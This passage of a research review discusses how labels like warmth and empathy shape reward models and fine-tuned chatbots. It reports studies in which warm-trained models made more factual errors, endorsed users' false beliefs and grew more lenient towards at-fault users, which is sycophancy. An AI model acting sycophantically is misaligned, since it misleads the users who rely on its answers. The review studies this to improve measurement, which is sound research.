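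PRISM's participants rated the importance of several qualities in a survey before their conversations. Afterwards, they rated how well their preferred response had performed on each quality and how much that quality had influenced their choice. Kirk and colleagues found that fluency, factuality and helpfulness formed a cluster. People who rated a response higher on one of these qualities also tended to say that the quality had influenced their choice. This link was much weaker for safety, possibly because few conversations raised any safety concern. The importance ratings from the survey correlated only weakly with either kind of later rating.

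### Do the extra labels improve a reward model?

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained reward models from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, including one on all five HelpSteer2 attributes and another on helpfulness alone. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the helpfulness model got 93.0 out of 100 and the five-attribute model got 92.4. The four extra labels did not improve the result on this test, but they may still be useful for purposes RewardBench does not directly measure, such as controlling the length of a chatbot's answers.

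The same project also had annotators choose between the two responses to each prompt. The strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, so "better" and "more helpful" were close to the same judgement. But when two responses had equal helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Because they could not declare a tie, some of these preferences may reflect differences in helpfulness too small for the five-point scale to capture, while others may reflect a different quality.

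Agreement in the finished data is high partly because the researchers filtered the judgements. Agreement on the raw preferences was 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after they kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair, dropped pairs on which even these were far apart, and then dropped pairs with no clear winner. This filtering gives a reward model cleaner examples to learn from, but it also removes many of the cases in which people with different ideas of a good response would have disagreed.

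### Finding the components afterwards

If people will not or cannot rate the components of "better" separately, a researcher can try to recover them from the choices. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers took about 550,000 pairs of responses and turned each response into an embedding. They then subtracted the embedding of the rejected response from that of the preferred one:

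z = embedding of preferred response − embedding of rejected response

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that explains the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can serve as a small reward model, because a response's position along it is a score. With embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter reward model, the first component had an accuracy of 73.5% on RewardBench, compared with 73.3% for a single score trained in the usual way.

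The strength of the first component fits the idea that one general quality dominates preference data. But the embeddings came from a model already trained to give responses a single quality score, so a dominant quality component is not very surprising. Later components did better on narrower tests. The best one for humour was right 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the usual single score. Luo and colleagues chose it from 100 components by its score on that same test, which had fewer examples than RewardBench, so part of the improvement may be luck.

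Luo and colleagues also worked out which mixture of components best predicted the preferred response on each test, and correlated the mixtures. Those for storytelling, humour and linguistic creativity correlated at about 0.87, and the researchers suggest that some of these attributes "may be redundant". The mixture for scientific rigour correlated negatively with those for storytelling (−0.35) and general chat (−0.46). These are correlations between the weights in a model, not between people's ratings. A high value means that the same features of a text help to predict both preferences, which could be true even if readers can easily tell a funny story from a creative one. The researchers did not inspect the components by hand to find out what each represents.

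### Seven qualities measured in three ways

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a way to look behind general quality in human ratings. They asked whether PRISM participants who called a quality important also gave higher ratings to responses that had more of it. Their analysis covers 1,396 participants, 29,347 responses and seven qualities: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints and fit with the participant's values. They measured each quality in three ways:

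- **Text proxy.** A single feature that a program can calculate. For factuality, it was the number of numerals and capitalised words per 100 words, and for safety the number of cautionary phrases.
- **Lens composite.** A weighted sum of twelve text features, with the weights chosen to predict how strongly participants perceived the quality.
- **Aggregate profile.** Other participants' average rating of the model that wrote the response, for that quality.

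For each measure, the researchers estimated how much more a quality counted in participants' ratings when they gave it a higher priority relative to the other six. The average coefficients were 0.00 for the text proxies, 0.33 for the lens composites and 0.85 for the aggregate profiles. For the profiles, participants whose priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher gave 0.85 more points for each standard deviation of that quality, a small effect on a scale of 1 to 100. The difference between the profiles and the proxies was statistically clear, but the researchers could not reliably distinguish the composites from either.

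Most of the text proxies probably did not measure what their names suggest, which would explain why the proxies alone suggest no link between people's stated priorities and what they reward. The density of numerals and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual people found a response (0.01), and cautionary phrases were unrelated to how safe they found it (−0.01). Length was a better but still weak guide to perceived factuality (0.09).

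General quality could have produced the result for the profiles, because the 21 models' profiles on the seven qualities correlated at 0.92 on average. Models that people found more factual were usually also the ones they found more creative and more helpful. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted each model's average across all seven qualities and repeated the analysis. The coefficient fell to 0.29 but was still clearly above zero. When they mismatched priorities and qualities, for example by pairing the importance of safety with the profile for another quality, the average coefficient was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same kind of analysis.

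This is good evidence that people perceive more than one general quality, even when their ratings of different qualities are highly correlated. A developer who merged all seven labels because of the 0.92 would lose information. But the study is observational, and the researchers added the comparison of the three measures after writing their analysis plan. The profiles also average many people's ratings, which makes them more reliable than the other measures and may explain part of their advantage.

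Ratings also depended on features that the survey never mentioned. Among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation more length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, and the use of lists and headings with one 1.93 points higher. Longer answers may have been rated higher because they contained more information, since the models had instructions to stay near 50 words. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Participants' priorities among the seven abstract qualities did not predict how much weight they gave length. Asking users about length therefore seems to be a better way for developers to learn how long answers should be than asking about helpfulness.

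### Rating empathy and choosing it

A rating can measure a perceived quality well and still fail to predict what people do. Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) describes a study in *Communications Psychology* by C. Daryl Cameron, Joshua Wenger and colleagues. Participants rated empathetic responses written by AI as better than those written by people, and said the AI's responses made them feel more heard, cared for and validated. Yet when they could choose who would respond, they tended to prefer a human. The researchers call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

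Participants also thought the AI's responses took more effort, and responses that seemed more effortful seemed more empathetic. In one experiment, even trained crisis responders mostly received lower empathy ratings than the AI. Frequent AI users were no more likely than others to choose the AI. The interview includes no effect sizes, so the size of either preference is unclear. The researchers mention that some participants did want empathy from AI.

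If a high empathy rating is supposed to predict whose support people will seek, the ratings in this study lack criterion validity. But the ratings and the choices may measure different things, because a rating describes the text of a response, while a choice also depends on who offers it. Someone may value a clumsy message from a person more than a graceful one from a machine, and Cameron suggests that people might accept less skilful empathy from a close friend for the same reason. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot to sound warmer can use such ratings as evidence about its wording, but needs other evidence to claim that people want its support.

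## What fine-tuning experiments show about model behaviour

Developers who fine-tune a chatbot to sound warmer usually want to change only its tone. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Nature*) tested whether the facts in the chatbot's answers also change. The experiment combined large conversational models with a broad psychological label, which most research on labels does not do.

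### Training five models to sound warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues defined a model's warmth by how well-meaning, trustworthy, friendly and sociable its replies make it seem to users. They took this definition from the stereotype content model, a social psychology theory that people judge others partly by whether they seem to intend help or harm. Under this definition, warmth is an impression users form, so researchers can measure it by asking people.

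The researchers operationalized warmth as a combination of four kinds of language: expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns such as "we", an informal register and validating language. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to be warmer without changing its meaning or facts. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives the full instructions. They told GPT-4o to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", offer reassurance, use contractions, and acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. A single rewritten reply could therefore contain all four kinds of language.

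The researchers fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the warm replies. They tracked the change in tone with SocioT Warmth, an automatic score that compares how probable a text is after phrases like "My friend said" and after phrases like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' outputs warmer than those of the original models. The researchers checked the rewriting on a smaller scale, by comparing 50 warm replies with the original replies.

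Both versions of each model then answered questions from four sets with known answers: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions) and Disinfo (conspiracy theories and other disinformation). GPT-4o marked the answers. On a sample, its agreement with two human markers, measured by kappa, was 0.81 and 0.73.

| Questions | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
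|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |
| Average, nothing added to the question | 7.43 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User expresses admiration for the model | 5.24 |
| User states a false belief | 11 |
| User states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

These increases are large relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%. On average, error rates rose by about 60%. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example. When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, an original model replied that he killed himself in Berlin in 1945. The warm version said that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea.

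The article's abstract puts the increase in warm models' errors at 10 to 30 points, but in the preprint's tables it ranges from 0.25 to 27.5 points, depending on the model and the type of message. The 11-point increase for false beliefs includes errors that warm models make anyway. The preprint estimates an increase of 7.6 points without a stated belief, so the belief itself added about 3.4. Sadness made the increase larger for Qwen-32b and both Llama models but smaller for Mistral-Small (from 15.1 to 9.2 points) and GPT-4o (from 4.1 to 2.3).

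### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several further tests. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A general loss of ability therefore cannot explain the errors of the four larger models. Warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a general weakening of safety training is unlikely.

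Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 points after adjustment for length.

For the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with replies in a "cold" style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below, and in 79% of the conditions they were significantly lower than the warm models'. Training on these conversations was therefore not enough to cause the errors. The article acknowledges that the warm and cold replies may differ in other ways, and a direct style could well improve accuracy by itself. Oxford's summary makes the stronger claim that "warmth itself is the cause".

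Finally, the researchers prompted three of the original models to be warm, without training them. Accuracy again tended to fall, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than with training. Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78.1% to 82.5% in the preprint.

None of these tests separates the effects of the four kinds of language bundled together as warmth. Validating language might teach a model to agree with users, and an informal register might remove the qualifications that keep an answer accurate, while saying "we" might do no harm. If validation causes most of the errors, a developer who makes a chatbot colder in every respect removes the other three kinds unnecessarily. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of inducing warmth would have the same effect, and they call for tests using other definitions of warmth.

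### A control with unchanged replies

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the cold control was not enough. They wanted a model trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times its size, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either the original or the warm replies. Three of their tests use the same question sets as Ibrahim and colleagues. Averaged over those three, accuracy fell as follows:

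| Model | Loss after original replies (points) | Loss after warm replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| Average | 6.3 | 5.9 |

Models trained on conversations that had not been rewritten to sound warm lost about as much accuracy on these tests as models trained on the rewritten ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the training conversations, which have many turns, and the tests, which mostly consist of single factual questions.

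The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues trained only small models and used far more data. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on larger models, and their 8-billion-parameter model was the one that lost general knowledge. Fine-tuning on old chat logs may damage small models whatever the tone of the replies, but reduce larger models' accuracy only when the replies are warm. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-form answers. Training a large model on the unchanged replies and then giving it false beliefs in a sad message would settle the matter, but nobody has yet done this.

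Tone still made a difference in some of Shi and colleagues' results. In a second experiment, they built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely, and wrote two sets of replies to the same prompts. One set was always warm, while the other was direct for mathematics, firm when a user pressed for agreement, professional for medicine and safety, and warm only for emotional support. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the models trained on varied tones were more honest in all three comparisons (42% against 27%, 51% against 22%, and 62% against 55%). But firm replies to users who want agreement probably also contain more disagreement, so content may explain part of this gap.

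Their results for emotional messages also differ from those of Ibrahim and colleagues. Adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark to a question made models more honest on MASK in all six configurations tested, but less accurate at medical reasoning in five of them. The finding that sadness makes warm models less accurate may therefore depend on the task.

Shi and colleagues also raise a measurement problem. They had people rate the empathy of different replies to the same question, then checked whether automatic scores picked the same reply as more empathetic. GPT-4o matched the human judgement in 78% of pairs, and SocioT Warmth in only 31%. Warmth and empathy are different constructs, so this does not invalidate SocioT as a measure of warmth. But it makes the human ratings in the *Nature* study better evidence than the automatic score, and the study's results should not be read as a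 finding about empathy in general.

Warm training data can also differ in the situations it shows. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned four small models and found that generic warm rewriting made two of them more likely to comply with harmful requests. When they instead paired disagreeable users with warm, calming replies, all four models became safer than before training and still sounded warmer.

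### Training on separate components

An early experiment did train on the components of empathy one at a time. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data*, wanted to make GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produce less toxic text. They trained a classifier on EPITOME and used it to pick the lines of non-toxic online comments that were most likely to contain at least some emotional reaction, interpretation or exploration. They then fine-tuned a helper model on 7,500 to 30,000 lines for each component. The helper's predictions then shifted the main model's choice of words. For each of 10,000 prompts, the researchers generated 25 continuations and recorded whether an automatic toxicity classifier, Perspective API, flagged at least one:

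| Helper trained on | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| Explorations (asking about feelings) | 9.9–11.9% |
| Interpretations (showing understanding) | 14.2–16.0% |
| Emotional reactions (warmth, concern) | 16.4–17.9% |
| All three combined | 14.7–16.3% |
| Random non-toxic lines | 15.6–17.7% |

One component of empathy, explorations, helped a lot, but emotional reactions did no better than random text. Combined, the components helped only a little. The advantage of explorations may not come from empathy, since they are mostly questions, and questions may be less likely to contain insults. Fine-tuning on explorations also produced less fluent text by the study's measure.

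In the nearest recent equivalent, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning in conversations with users simulated by another language model. The reward was the simulated user's emotional reaction. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied only the share of such users, from 0% to 50%. The model being trained was not shown what any user wanted.

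The test used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had judged half of the writers to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the writer that they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault writers, and training without validation-seeking users left this rate almost unchanged. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training raised the rate by 3.1 points as measured by one judge model and 4.4 points as measured by another.

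The model might have lost its ability to tell who was at fault, or it might have kept the ability and become more lenient. Signal-detection theory separates the two. If H is the share of innocent writers the model endorses, F is the share of at-fault writers it endorses, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

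The original model endorsed 61% of the innocent writers, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to half lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. Applied to the original model, these changes correspond to endorsing about 79% of innocent writers and 50% of those at fault. The model still distinguished the two groups but had become more lenient towards both. Endorsement rose almost as much for at-fault writers who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who did not ask (13 points).

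A separate measure of emotional validation did not rise in the same replies. Its changes ranged from −8.4 to +1.8 points. Under this measure, a warm reply counts as validating even if it goes on to name the writer's fault. "Validation" therefore covers at least two things: acknowledging how someone feels and endorsing what they did. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) draws the same distinction and notes that warm wording makes the two hard to tell apart on the surface. Ibrahim and colleagues asked only for validation of feelings in their rewriting instructions, but their models also endorsed false beliefs.

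Zhang and colleagues' result is good evidence that endorsement can increase without warmth. They did not test whether warmth can increase without endorsement, because no version of the model learned warm wording alone. The controlled runs also used one small model and simulated users. In a partial replication on Llama-3.1-8B, endorsement rose slightly in one run even without validation-seekers.

Prompting larger models produces a related pattern. *FIGS* (2026) scores eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, separately for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for failing to validate a user when validation is appropriate. With an ordinary prompt, the models failed 26% to 64% of the sycophancy scenarios, while seven of the eight failed no more than 5.5% of the validation scenarios. A prompt to prioritise accuracy raised validation failures in all eight,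 for example from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6-Astra and from 1.8% to 12.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. A developer who used one combined score for good support could miss this increase.

### Dialect and toxicity labels

The best-known case of a model learning a nuisance variable from its labels concerns African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American English were more likely to carry labels such as "offensive" and "abusive" in widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on the data were up to twice as likely to label these tweets offensive as they were other tweets.

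The association could reflect a real difference in what people wrote, so Sap and colleagues ran an experiment in which they told some annotators a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. These annotators called fewer of the tweets in African American English offensive. Much of the original labelling had evidently depended on annotators misjudging ordinary words in an unfamiliar dialect. This error was consistent enough for a classifier to learn, unlike the harm ratings in PluriHarms.

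In 2021, Xuhui Zhou and colleagues compared remedies for this problem. According to Lahnala and colleagues, they found that relabelling the data worked better than trying to correct a model trained on biased labels. The same year, Albert Xu and colleagues studied language models that developers had adjusted to produce less toxic text. The adjusted models became worse at continuing text in African American English because the methods had exploited accidental associations in the toxicity data. The annotators' mistake therefore affected text-generating models as well as classifiers. It may also affect the GPT-2 experiment on empathy components, which relied on Perspective API. Sap and colleagues had found that this classifier gave some phrases in African American English much higher toxicity scores than their equivalents in mainstream English.

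### How a label could produce the behaviour

The dialect case has a clear cause, but the errors of warm models could have several. The model may learn the easiest component of the label and neglect the rest, like the model in the earlier calculation that learned only concern and still correlated at 0.95 with an empathy label. Every warm reply has a friendly tone, but only a few need to correct a mistaken user, so training may teach the tone much more thoroughly. The errors could also come from a nuisance variable, such as brevity or the style of old chat logs. A third possibility is that the model learned an association that exists in human writing. People often soften or withhold unwelcome facts to be kind, so a model that predicts human text well should associate warmth with agreement.

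Different experiments should give different results depending on the cause:

| Experiment | If the model learns the easiest component | If it learns a nuisance variable | If it learned an association from human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt a model to be warm, without training | No extra errors | No extra errors | Extra errors |
| Train on replies with the nuisance variable but no warmth | No extra errors | Extra errors | No extra errors |
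| Add many warm replies that correct the user | Errors fall | Little change | Errors fall, but may return on unfamiliar topics |

The first experiment favours human text as the source of the association between warmth and lower accuracy, with exceptions. Warm prompts reduced accuracy for some models in the *Nature* study, and Shi and colleagues found that a warm prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%. But a warm prompt improved Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions, so the association cannot be equally strong in every model.

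Research on models' internal activity also suggests a link between warmth and sycophancy. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) shifted the activity of Llama 2 7B Chat in a direction that corresponds to less sycophancy. Its sycophancy score fell from 85.0 to 46.0, and its warmth score fell from 61.5 to 26.5. Shifting the activity towards warmth left sycophancy at 84.5, perhaps only because it had little room to rise. Separating the two directions mathematically recovered part of the warmth (42 to 43) while keeping sycophancy at 51.5. The two traits overlap in this small, old model but are not identical.

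Prompting a chatbot cannot show where the association came from, because the chatbot has already been through several stages of training. The association might come from human text, from the example replies used in fine-tuning, or from raters who prefer agreeable answers. Raters are a plausible source, since *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people consistently perceived more empathy in replies they also found more sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from three open families after each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training.

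Yang and colleagues used three tests of sycophancy and found that fine-tuning on example replies did not affect all three in the same way. It made all three models less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, but more likely to echo a user's opinions and to protect a user's self-image. Scores on the self-image test rose from 41–53% to 75–84%, and preference training then changed them by no more than 4 points. Giving way on facts was thus common before any fine-tuning, while much of the social sycophancy came from the example replies that developers chose. "Sycophancy" looks like another jingle, a single name used for different behaviours.

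Existing studies partly answer the question behind the second experiment in the table. Length explains little of the effect in the *Nature* study, but the style or format of the chat logs may explain most of the damage to small models in the study by Shi and colleagues. Nobody has trained a model on replies that are informal without being empathetic or validating. A full test would need 16 versions of the same replies, because each of the four kinds of language could be present or absent. This is feasible for models of this size.

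For the third experiment, Cheung and Yang's calming replies and Shi and colleagues' firm replies both suggest that better examples help, although neither study held everything else constant. Such examples matter most if the association comes from human text. In that case, the model would become less accurate even if the warmth label were entirely valid and every training reply were both warm and accurate. Relabelling, which helped with dialect, would change nothing. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding replies that are warm but still disagree with the user, such as those of skilled therapists.

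## How to review a label's components before training

If a developer discovers after training that an "empathy" label rewarded agreement, they have to collect new labels and train again. Checking a few hundred examples for such problems beforehand usually takes less work. The nine steps below combine standard methods for building psychological tests with checks designed for text.

A hypothetical company wants to fine-tune a support chatbot on replies that score highly for "empathy". It divides the label into four components: recognizing the user's feeling, taking their perspective, expressing concern and validating their view. One message in its data reads "Dad's back in hospital and the doctors have given up on him." All figures about its label are also illustrative.

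### Use, definitions and expert review (steps 1 to 3)

Step 1 is to state the intended use. The company writes, "Choose replies that adults in distress will find supportive and that will not mislead them." The label therefore describes a reply, and nobody has to decide whether a chatbot has feelings. The statement also affects how to combine the components. If the company adds up the component scores, a very warm reply can score well despite a complete misunderstanding, so it may be better to require a minimum score on each component.

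Step 2 is to define each component, with rules for what counts and what doesn't, and some borderline cases:

| Component | Counts | Does not count | Borderline reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the feeling | Referring to a feeling that the message expresses or implies | An emotion word that doesn't fit | "That sounds hard." |
| Perspective-taking | Showing how the situation looks to this user | Repeating the user's words | "This must bring back his last stay." |
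| Expressing concern | Showing care for the user | Politeness, such as "Thanks for reaching out" | "Please get some sleep tonight." |
| Validating the user's view | Telling the user that their reaction makes sense | Not contradicting the user | "Anyone would think they'd given up." |

The company has to decide each borderline case and record the reason. *The Proxy Presumption* recommends that researchers start in a similar way, by listing a construct's parts and the likely nuisance variables, then collecting texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline on the construct. Without such examples, annotators make their own rules. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, experts rated "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" as a weak attempt to explore someone's experience because it pushed the effort back onto that person, but a crowdworker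 gave it the highest possible score.

Randhawa and colleagues read 300 examples before writing their rules for deciding whether a reply to a patient's question should express warmth. Serious symptoms and worry about a relative were among the signs that it should, while routine health management and purely factual questions were signs that warmth was unnecessary. Annotators had to name the sign that best justified each decision, which makes it easier to find out why two annotators disagree.

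Some evidence suggests that such rules change the labels. OpenAI's o1, given only a definition, agreed with the annotators on 62% of test questions about whether a reply should show understanding. GPT-4o, which was also given the detailed signs, agreed with them on 83% of a larger set. But these are different models, and the annotators had learned the same signs GPT-4o was given, so the comparison doesn't show that the rules made the labels more valid.

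Step 3 is to ask experts whether each component belongs in the label. In 1975 Charles Lawshe proposed a simple summary of their answers. If n of N experts call a component essential, then

content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

With nine of ten experts, this is (9 − 5) / 5 = 0.8. The ratio is 1 if everyone says yes, 0 if the experts divide equally and negative if most say no. The company asks ten counsellors and communication researchers:

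| Component | Experts who call it essential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | 10 | 1.0 |
| Recognizing the feeling | 9 | 0.8 |
| Expressing concern | 8 | 0.6 |
| Validating the user's view | 4 | −0.2 |

If ten experts answered by tossing a coin, at least nine would say yes about 1% of the time, and at least eight about 5% of the time. A ratio of 0.8 (nine yes answers) is therefore unlikely to be luck, while 0.6 (eight) is less certain. But experts with the same training may overlook the same problems, and the ratio cannot identify a component that the company forgot to list. The company should also ask the panel what is missing, and include some people who have needed this kind of support.

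The experts' reasons are more useful than the ratio. Five of the six who rejected validation would accept "It makes sense that you're frightened" but not "You're right, they've given up on him." The company therefore decides to ask separately whether the reply validates the user's feeling and whether it endorses the user's account of events.

### Pilot, reliability and structure (steps 4 to 6)

Step 4 is a pilot in which annotators rate each component separately. Thirty annotators rate 30 replies each, so three people rate each of 300 replies. For each reply, they answer two questions per component, because the analysis of structure needs at least two. Dividing validation brings the number of components to five, so there are ten questions.

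Annotators need practice before the pilot. Randhawa and colleagues trained theirs on batches of 50, 50 and 100 questions, held a meeting after each batch to resolve misunderstandings, and left the practice questions out of the later analysis.

A larger project can also measure how strict each annotator is. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020), more than 11,000 annotators rated social media comments on ten components of hate speech, including insult, dehumanization and violence. Each annotator received 26 comments, six of them from a reference set that many people rated. This overlap let the researchers estimate how strict each annotator was, even though most people rated different comments.

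The researchers also chose extra comments that were likely to be hateful or supportive, since a random sample would contain few of either. The company would likewise find few replies that are accurate but cold in a random sample, so it should add some to the pilot. It should also record how it chose them, because the mixture affects every correlation it calculates afterwards.

Step 5 is to calculate reliability for each component. The company shows annotators some of the same replies again after three weeks, so it can also see whether they agree with themselves:

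| Component | Agreement between annotators (kappa) | Agreement with own earlier answers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the feeling | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Perspective-taking | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Expressing concern | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Validating the feeling | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Endorsing the user's account | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The problem with perspective-taking is easy to miss because the average agreement between annotators, 0.62, looks respectable. Each annotator judges perspective-taking consistently, but they use different standards. The company should therefore ask them how they understand the question and clarify the definition, rather than hire more annotators, which would not help.

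Step 6 is to find out which components the annotators can distinguish. Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many questions. It models the answer to each question as

answer = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + … + error

where F₁ and F₂ are factors and each λ, called a loading, indicates how strongly the answer depends on that factor. Two questions that depend only on the same factor, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. In the pilot, three factors fit well, with these average loadings:

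| Questions about | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the feeling | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Perspective-taking | 0.76 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Expressing concern | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Validating the feeling | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Endorsing the user's account | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

The company might name the factors "understanding", "warmth" and "agreement", but these names are its own interpretation of the results. The number of factors is also partly a matter of judgement, so it is worth checking whether the same pattern appears in a second set of replies.

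The heterotrait-monotrait ratio compares two components at a time. It divides the average correlation between questions about different components by the typical correlation between questions about the same component:

ratio = r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB)

Here r_AB is the average correlation between questions about component A and questions about component B, and r_AA and r_BB are the average correlations between questions within each component. Like the older correction for unreliability, the ratio estimates how strongly two components would correlate without random error. For recognizing the feeling and perspective-taking, the ratio is 0.56 / √(0.64 × 0.58) ≈ 0.92. For expressing concern and validating the feeling, it is 0.50 / √(0.62 × 0.55) ≈ 0.86.

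Researchers often treat ratios above 0.85 or 0.90 as a sign that two measures are not distinct, so whether a ratio of 0.86 passes depends on which cutoff they use. Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021), in *HTMT2*, point out that the ratio assumes every question depends equally strongly on its component, which is unlikely in most studies. They propose a version that relaxes this assumption.

A halo effect can also raise the ratio. To reduce its influence, the company can correlate one annotator's answers about concern with another annotator's answers about validation, and calculate the correlations within each component across annotators too.

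### Merge, split, rename or drop?

The company writes down rules for these decisions before it sees the results:

| Decision | When to make it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | Annotators cannot separate two components even in replies written to differ, and the use does not require the distinction | Merges "expressing concern" with "validating the feeling" |
| Split | Questions about one component depend on different factors, or experts accept only part of it | Divides "validating the user's view" into feeling and account |
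| Rename | The questions measure something useful that the name does not describe | Calls the merged component "emotional support" |
| Drop | The component conflicts with the intended use, or stays unreliable after revision | Removes "endorsing the user's account" from the empathy score |

A cut-off of 0.90 would have led to different decisions about merging. Recognizing the feeling and perspective-taking have the higher ratio (0.92), but the company keeps them apart. It writes replies such as "You sound frightened", which identifies the feeling but shows no understanding of the situation, and "You must be relieved he's in good hands", which refers to the situation but gets the feeling wrong. Annotators easily tell these apart. The two components evidently correlate in the pilot because people who recognize a feeling usually understand its cause, and a chatbot may not follow that pattern.

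Concern and validation have the lower ratio (0.86), but annotators still confuse them in replies written to differ in concern and validation, and the company would not treat the two differently. Adding both to a total score would also count warmth twice.

The experts' ratings of the nine components of Perceived Empathy, described earlier, were so strongly related that eight of the components looked redundant. That result came from only 50 conversations, so it is a good reason to test whether people can tell "validated" from "accepted", but a weak reason to merge all eight. A low correlation does not by itself justify dropping a component either, because the components of a formative construct need not correlate.

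You can drop a component from a score and keep its labels. The company still records whether each reply endorses the user's account, because it wants to know if training makes the chatbot too agreeable.

### Nuisance variables and the "gratitude" test (step 7)

Step 7 is to look for influences on the labels that don't belong to the components. A regression can estimate how much of a score nuisance variables explain:

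score = a + b₁ × length + b₂ × topic + … + error

In the pilot, length explains 3% of the variance in scores for perspective-taking and 24% for emotional support. The higher figure is not necessarily a fault, because comforting someone may take more words. To find out, the company adds neutral information to 50 replies and has new annotators rate them. The lengthened replies score an average of 0.4 points higher for emotional support on a five-point scale, so annotators respond to length itself. The company adds a warning and some examples to the guideline, then repeats the test.

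*The Proxy Presumption* includes such regressions in its Construct Validity Protocol, a procedure for checking measures of social constructs in text. In the protocol's three phases, researchers define the construct, design a measure that depends less on nuisance variables, and report the evidence on Validity Cards. The cards cover the measure's stability, its agreement with an independent measure, nuisance variables, whether it separates cases agreed to be high from those agreed to be low, and whether it predicts an outcome outside the dataset.

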